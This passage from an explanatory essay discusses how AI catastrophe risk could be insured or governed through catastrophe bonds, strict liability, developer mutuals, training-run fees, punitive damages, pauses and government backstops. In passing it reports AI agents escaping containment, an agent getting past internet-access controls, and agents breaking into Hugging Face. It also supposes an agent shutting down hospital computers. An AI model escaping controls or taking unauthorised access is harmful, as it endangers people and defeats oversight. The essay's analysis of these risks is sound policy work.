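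The mechanism behind the infinity applies less well to AI, though. It depends on a series of ever deeper disasters, whereas people who fear extinction from AI worry about one outcome with a fixed severity and an unknown probability. The expected loss is that probability multiplied by a very large number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses this simpler approach to calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. With a growth rate of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept at most 0.0028%, or about one chance in 36,000. With a risk aversion of 1 or less, the planner would accept much more. The acceptable risk therefore still depends heavily on preferences that economists dispute.

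Nordhaus's asteroid objection applies unchanged to AI. It also raises Sunstein's objection to precaution again, because AI might help prevent other disasters.

The theorem doesn't prove that AI losses are uninsurable. It is about how much a society should sacrifice to avoid disaster, while an insurer has to estimate what it will pay in claims, and a policy limit makes that amount finite. The theorem is, however, a reason to doubt any exact figure for the value of preventing an AI catastrophe.

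### Evidence that insurers could price AI

The history of nuclear power suggests that insurers can price a risk without much data. They sold reactor cover in 1957 with almost no accident record, and Trout and colleagues call the insurers' prices remarkably accurate by the 1970s. Underwriters could do the same for AI. But the first nuclear policies covered only a tiny share of the official worst-case estimate, so they don't show that insurers could price a whole catastrophe.

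AI underwriters already use test results in place of claims history, and Trout and colleagues give evidence that tests can distinguish between systems that look alike. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several leading models of similar ability, the results varied widely, apparently because some developers had installed better safeguards. A copyright insurer could reasonably charge those developers less. Governments could also share summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

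Test scores are much less useful for predicting extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would need to include to help evaluate arguments for it. They conclude that the process leading to extinction might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. If so, a good test score would be weak evidence that an AI won't cause extinction.

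### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Supporters of insurance also hope that investors could price risks that underwriters cannot. The guest article *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. Each developer would pay investors a yearly return that included a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety, so safer developers would pay less.

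The article assumes an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year. Investors in new and poorly understood risks also want a margin, which the article puts at four to six times the expected loss, so developers would pay a total of 10% to 14% a year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 1% of the $50 billion that Trout and colleagues consider the limit of private insurance. The article describes this as a starting point and suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

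The price would be a weaker guide to the risk than the bond's supporters hope. If investors accepted 12%, the article's margins would imply an expected loss of between 1.7% and 2.4%. But the article also cites margins of two to five times on past catastrophe bonds, which would imply 2% to 4%. Investors would also want extra compensation because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably make AI shares fall too. The article suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology companies, but that would cost money. It also argues that a failed sale would be informative, since it might mean that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could equally mean that investors had no way to judge the risk.

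An AI developer knows far more about its systems than investors do, including which safeguards failed last month, whereas the seller of a hurricane bond has no secret knowledge of next year's weather. The developers most worried about their own systems would have the strongest reason to issue bonds. Investors would then raise the price for everyone, and safer developers might drop out. The proposed index is meant to solve this through public disclosure and outside audits. Trout and colleagues reply that bonds therefore cannot replace setting standards and inspecting companies. They add that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors must hand over the full amount in advance.

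The bond also needs a clear trigger. If it depends on damages awarded by a court, victims could wait years for their money. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would allow faster payment but might not match the disasters the bond is meant to cover. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful.

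A bond against extinction would have the same price whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten, so its price could not be used to measure the risk. Suppose a developer issues a $1 billion bond on which investors lose their money only if humanity dies out. Investors would get their money back in every future in which they were alive to spend it, so they should accept the same interest as on a safe bond. The developer would have no reason to offer more, since nobody would be there to use the payout.

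Insuring smaller disasters might still reduce the risk of extinction, as both AI Frontiers and Trout and colleagues suggest. A developer that improves its containment of AI agents to get a cheaper policy also makes it harder for a more dangerous system to escape. This works to the extent that smaller, insurable accidents have the same causes as extinction. If a system could cause extinction without causing a smaller accident first, premiums would give its developer no reason to guard against that.

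## How governments could act where AI cannot be insured

If private insurers can cover AI catastrophes only up to about $50 billion, as Trout and colleagues estimate, governments have to decide what to do about larger ones. They could back a new insurance scheme, charge developers for harm that nobody could compensate, stop the most dangerous work, or let it go ahead and prepare for accidents. Most advocates combine two or more of these.

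### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Companies buy liability insurance because they might lose in court. In 2025 a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Legal scholars replied in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) that insurance probably would not work without liability. Under ordinary American law, a victim must usually prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when experts disagree about what careful development involves.

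In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed a special law for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The model's developer would be liable up to a cap without proof of fault, and victims could not sue anyone else.

Trout chose developers because they can usually reduce the danger most cheaply. The more a system acts on its own, the less the company using it can do to prevent an accident. Suppose a software firm builds a scheduling agent on a developer's model, and the agent shuts down the computers at 40 hospitals. Patients could sue only the developer, even if the hospitals had ignored warnings. Under most such laws, the developer could then try to recover money from the software firm or the hospitals.

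Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay twice, because many victims already have health insurance that covers the same injuries, and companies would pass on the cost of the extra liability cover through higher prices. Victims would be worse off unless strict liability made AI much safer. This argument is strong for ordinary accidents but weaker for a disaster that kills thousands of people, because many victims' own policies would exclude it or run out.

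### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

Trout would also require developers to buy insurance, since they could be unable to pay the damages after a catastrophe. He adds that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An annual premium would make that developer pay according to someone else's estimate of the danger.

In his 2025 paper, Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for AI harms in general. Insurers would compete for this business, exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and learn the right price only as claims came in. He prefers to require insurance only of the few most advanced developers, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more, and to forbid exclusions for biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Under his proposal, the largest companies could not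 meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would not be independent enough to restrain them.

Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects them to refuse to sell much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, so ten years of premiums would equal the full payout. Cyber cover typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit.

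A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance that nobody sells would stop development altogether. Trout calls that a pyrrhic victory, so he wants developers to form a mutual and insure one another, as nuclear plant owners do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If they refused, the government could force insurers to offer coverage through a joint pool, at a higher price.

The 2026 report by Trout and colleagues makes such a mutual one part of a larger scheme. Private insurers and catastrophe bonds would supply some of the cover, the developers' mutual would add more, and the government would pay for losses above that. The report gives only illustrative proportions for these layers.

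The nuclear scheme can spread a $15.8 billion levy over 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to pay about $3.2 billion to raise the same amount, probably just when a disaster had frightened off their customers and investors. The blogger aashishreddy also points out that reactor designs were fairly stable and that investigators could trace radiation back to a plant. By contrast, if a model helped someone make a biological weapon through several intermediate steps, a court might struggle to decide whether the model had caused the deaths.

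### What cyber insurers did for security

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because cyber insurers did little to improve computer security. Most cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires, which missed details such as whether a firm had set up its encryption properly. They based most premiums on a firm's revenue or industry, so one that spent $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as before. Insurers who asked for more intrusive checks risked losing customers to rivals.

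Cyber insurers also lacked good evidence about which protections worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the findings were used in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this problem to be worse for AI, because experts agree even less about which safeguards work and a victim may never learn whether an attacker used AI to write malicious software. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers would mostly help AI companies avoid liability rather than prevent accidents.

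Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude prices would help. A premium based only on a company's size and the scale of its operations rises as the company deploys more AI, so it discourages excessive activity even if the insurer cannot tell which developers are careful. He adds that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on requiring some basic protections, such as a second login step. A no-fault rule would also give lawyers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

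His historical example is workplace insurance. After American employers became liable in the 1910s for injuries to their workers, insurers sent engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories and labour laws changed in other ways during those decades, so insurers' work explains only part of the decline.

Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a market where many insurers compete for thousands of customers. A mutual with a handful of members could inspect each one closely and would not risk losing them to a rival. I think this answers much of their objection, but the mutual would still need expertise that is mostly found inside the companies it insures. Trout suggests that those companies lend it engineers. He does not expect insurers to replace public regulators, who in the nuclear industry can shut down a plant whatever its insurers think.

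### A fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government promise to cover losses that no insurer or mutual could pay, and charge developers a compulsory fee for every training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

The government also charged a fee for the nuclear guarantee, but it calculated the fee by multiplying each reactor's maximum power by a fixed amount, so an owner could not lower it by running a plant more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to reflect the estimated danger, so that developers pay less if they reduce that danger.

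A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a yearly survey of experts, including government researchers, insurers and AI developers, would estimate how likely it was. Since nobody could check the experts' answers against a record of past disasters, Trout proposes scoring them with the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004.

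1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether the yearly chance of a given disaster is above or below 0.1%.
2. Each expert also predicts how the other experts will answer.
3. An answer earns a bonus if more people give it than the group predicted. Suppose 40% answer "above", and the average prediction was 25%. Everyone who answered "above" scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47.
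4. The 60% who answered "below" score the logarithm of 60/75, or about −0.22, because their answer was less common than predicted.

Experts also earn points for accurately predicting the others' answers. An expert who has seen worrying evidence will usually think others have seen some of it too, and that people who haven't will underestimate how many share the worry. So she expects her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. This holds only if she believes most of the others are answering honestly, so Trout would have independent experts far outnumber developers.

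Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for good scores, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, each developer could affect only its competitors' fees, which would give it a reason to break any agreement to lie but might also encourage it to exaggerate how dangerous its competitors are. The scoring also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so a false belief shared by most experts would be reflected in the fee.

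The fee should equal the yearly chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss at 0.1%, developers should pay a total of $1 billion a year. That would average $100 million per training run if five developers each trained two large models a year. The yearly total would be $10 billion if experts put the chance at 1%, and $100 million if they put it at 0.01%. Even $10 billion is only 2.5% of the $400 billion a year that technology companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure.

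The fee changes greatly if the calculation includes human extinction. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, so a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would require a fee of $80 trillion a year, about 70% of the world's annual output. At a one-in-a-million chance, the fee would be $80 billion a year. It would fall to $1 billion only if the chance were one in 80 million.

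No developer could pay $80 trillion, so the fee would amount to a ban. As with Weitzman's calculations about climate change, the result depends mostly on the value assigned to survival. Trout leaves that choice to the government agency, which would therefore influence the fee more than any of the experts. He also acknowledges that the government, too, would be judgment-proof after an existential catastrophe.

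Trout recommends spending the money on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more for projects with many supporters, using a method called quadratic financing. The method adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million and is the only contributor, the project receives only that $4 million. The method therefore favours research that benefits the whole industry, but a developer could cheat by splitting its gift among several front companies.

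### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil would have courts charge developers for the same risk after an accident. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he considers an AI system that kills a million people. Its developer could not pay the full damages, so ordinary damages would give the developer no reason to prevent an even larger disaster. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, in smaller cases linked to the larger danger.

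In a simplified example, an AI agent escapes during a test and causes $10 million of damage. The court finds that the test also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also finds that one such test in five leads to an accident that a victim can sue over. If the court adds $500 million to the compensation, developers will pay an average of $100 million per test for the disaster risk.

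The approach depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when such warnings are unlikely. Developers could also learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. If the developer in the example made small escapes ten times rarer but left the chance of disaster unchanged, its average payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Weil acknowledged this problem in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that damages should depend heavily on whether measures that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

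Trout also objects that American courts might find that such damages violate developers' right to due process, that juries would produce erratic estimates, and that developers might invest in lawyers instead of safety. I think the fee is better suited to dangers that give no warning, since developers would pay before any accident. But punitive damages let a court examine a real failure in detail. A case over the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, could reveal more about a developer's safeguards than a survey would.

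In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with scholars who want liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. By February 2026 he was also proposing insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

### Stopping training or release

A government that distrusts every estimate can restrict the activity itself. It could forbid training runs above a certain size, or license a developer only after it shows that its model is safe enough. Companies can also set their own thresholds and stop when a model crosses one.

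| Measure | Who decides | On what evidence | Precaution in Ewald's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a set size | Legislators | The planned number of calculations | Yes, because nobody yet knows what the model could do |
| Licence before release | A regulator | Tests by the developer and outsiders | Yes, if the developer must answer unproven suspicions |
| Company threshold | The company | Mostly its own tests | Partly, because the company can change the rule |
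| Pause after an escape | The company | An accident that has happened | Hardly, since the danger is no longer just suspected |

The pauses of 2026 were decisions by companies. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber attacks under the company's own rules, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). This came close to Ewald's description, because OpenAI acted on a danger it had not confirmed. But OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with limits on its cyber abilities.

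Later that month, OpenAI stopped more of its work, including all other training of its most capable models. By then an agent had got past controls on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Stopping at that point was closer to ordinary prevention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to Ewald's position by calling for companies and governments to control the speed of progress before a catastrophe happened.

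Sunstein's objection to precaution applies here, because delay also harms people. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 using Anthropic's Mythos model, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025. A complete ban on Mythos would have left many of those flaws in place. Anthropic instead gave early access to companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

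Rival developers are a harder problem, because they can take on the customers and staff of a company that stops. Suppose each of five developers has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, for a total of about 0.5%. If one stops, the total falls to 0.4%. But if its customers and staff move to the other four and raise each one's chance by a quarter, the total returns to 0.5%. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A national law would remove this problem between American companies, but not between countries.

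### Reporting incidents and planning for disasters

Preparedness measures are less demanding for developers. Companies report accidents and let outsiders audit their safeguards, while officials plan for emergencies. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting to liability. They think American regulators wasted about twenty years by leaving insurers to collect data on cyber attacks, when a reporting law could have shown which protections worked. Trout also supports disclosure laws, and he and his colleagues want a voluntary database where companies can report failures anonymously, as pilots and air traffic controllers do through a NASA system.

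AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes an AI version of the exercise that the U.S. Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Insurers could, for example, estimate what they would owe if one company's model failed in thousands of hospitals and banks on the same day. The exercise could show which policies would pay and which hospitals had no manual alternative, though it would not show how likely such a failure is.

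The main objection to preparedness is that it lets the dangerous activity continue. An emergency plan that halves the damage from a $1 trillion disaster reduces the expected damage as much as a rule that halves the disaster's probability, but the plan leaves the disaster just as likely, and people would still die in it. No emergency plan could limit the damage from extinction. Reports of small failures could help prevent extinction, but only if somebody had the power to act on them.

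### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States relied mainly on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

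- monitoring of their models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the process.

The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders contains no penalty for breaking it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does state that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

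CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* reported that David Sacks praised the accord for needing neither an act of Congress nor an international treaty, while Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Sacks suggested that insurers might deny cover to directors over problems reported under the accord. This would give the accord some force, but it depends on the wording of private policies, and insurers competing for a large client could agree to remove the condition. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and its first report is due in early 2027.

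States have gone further, though cautiously. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but does not require independent audits. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. For a billion-dollar incident, that is at most a thousandth of the damage, so the law will work mainly through publicity. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

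Members of Congress have proposed both reducing and expanding AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the same year, would let people sue developers for defective AI systems as they can sue makers of other defective products. Neither bill had become law when Trump signed the accord.

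The European Union has the strongest precautionary powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Victims can still use the EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

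None of these measures guarantees payment after a catastrophe. Some people in the industry have called for a federal liability backstop, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes one modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for uses such as health care and self-driving cars.

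### What a backstop would commit taxpayers to

Suppose the American government promised to pay AI losses between $50 billion and $1 trillion. It would owe $950 billion for a disaster that reached the top of that range. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 0.1%, the promise would cost an average of $950 million a year, which the government could recover through a fee on developers. If the true chance were 1% and the fee stayed the same, taxpayers would be subsidizing developers by almost $8.6 billion a year.

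*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state compensation can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. Countries might also compete for AI companies by loosening their rules. According to the same paper, few scholars support fully state-funded schemes unless the state is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

Trout and colleagues answer that taxpayers already carry much of this risk, since no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A government that promises help in advance can demand something in return, such as payments, security measures and access to information. They also note that the nuclear scheme has earned the American government a modest profit. This is a good argument for charging developers, but a formal guarantee would still replace a political choice about whether to help with a legal obligation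 to pay.

Congress would have to choose the ceiling, the price, and whether to cover developers directly or reinsure their insurers. MATS's *Cristian Trout*, which describes research projects he has offered to supervise, adds that the government could either try to price the risk precisely or require security measures instead. An official would also have to certify that AI had caused a disaster, perhaps while the companies involved were under contract to the same government. Trout wants any such programme to expire or to make companies carry more of the risk over time, although Congress has kept extending its temporary terrorism insurance programme.
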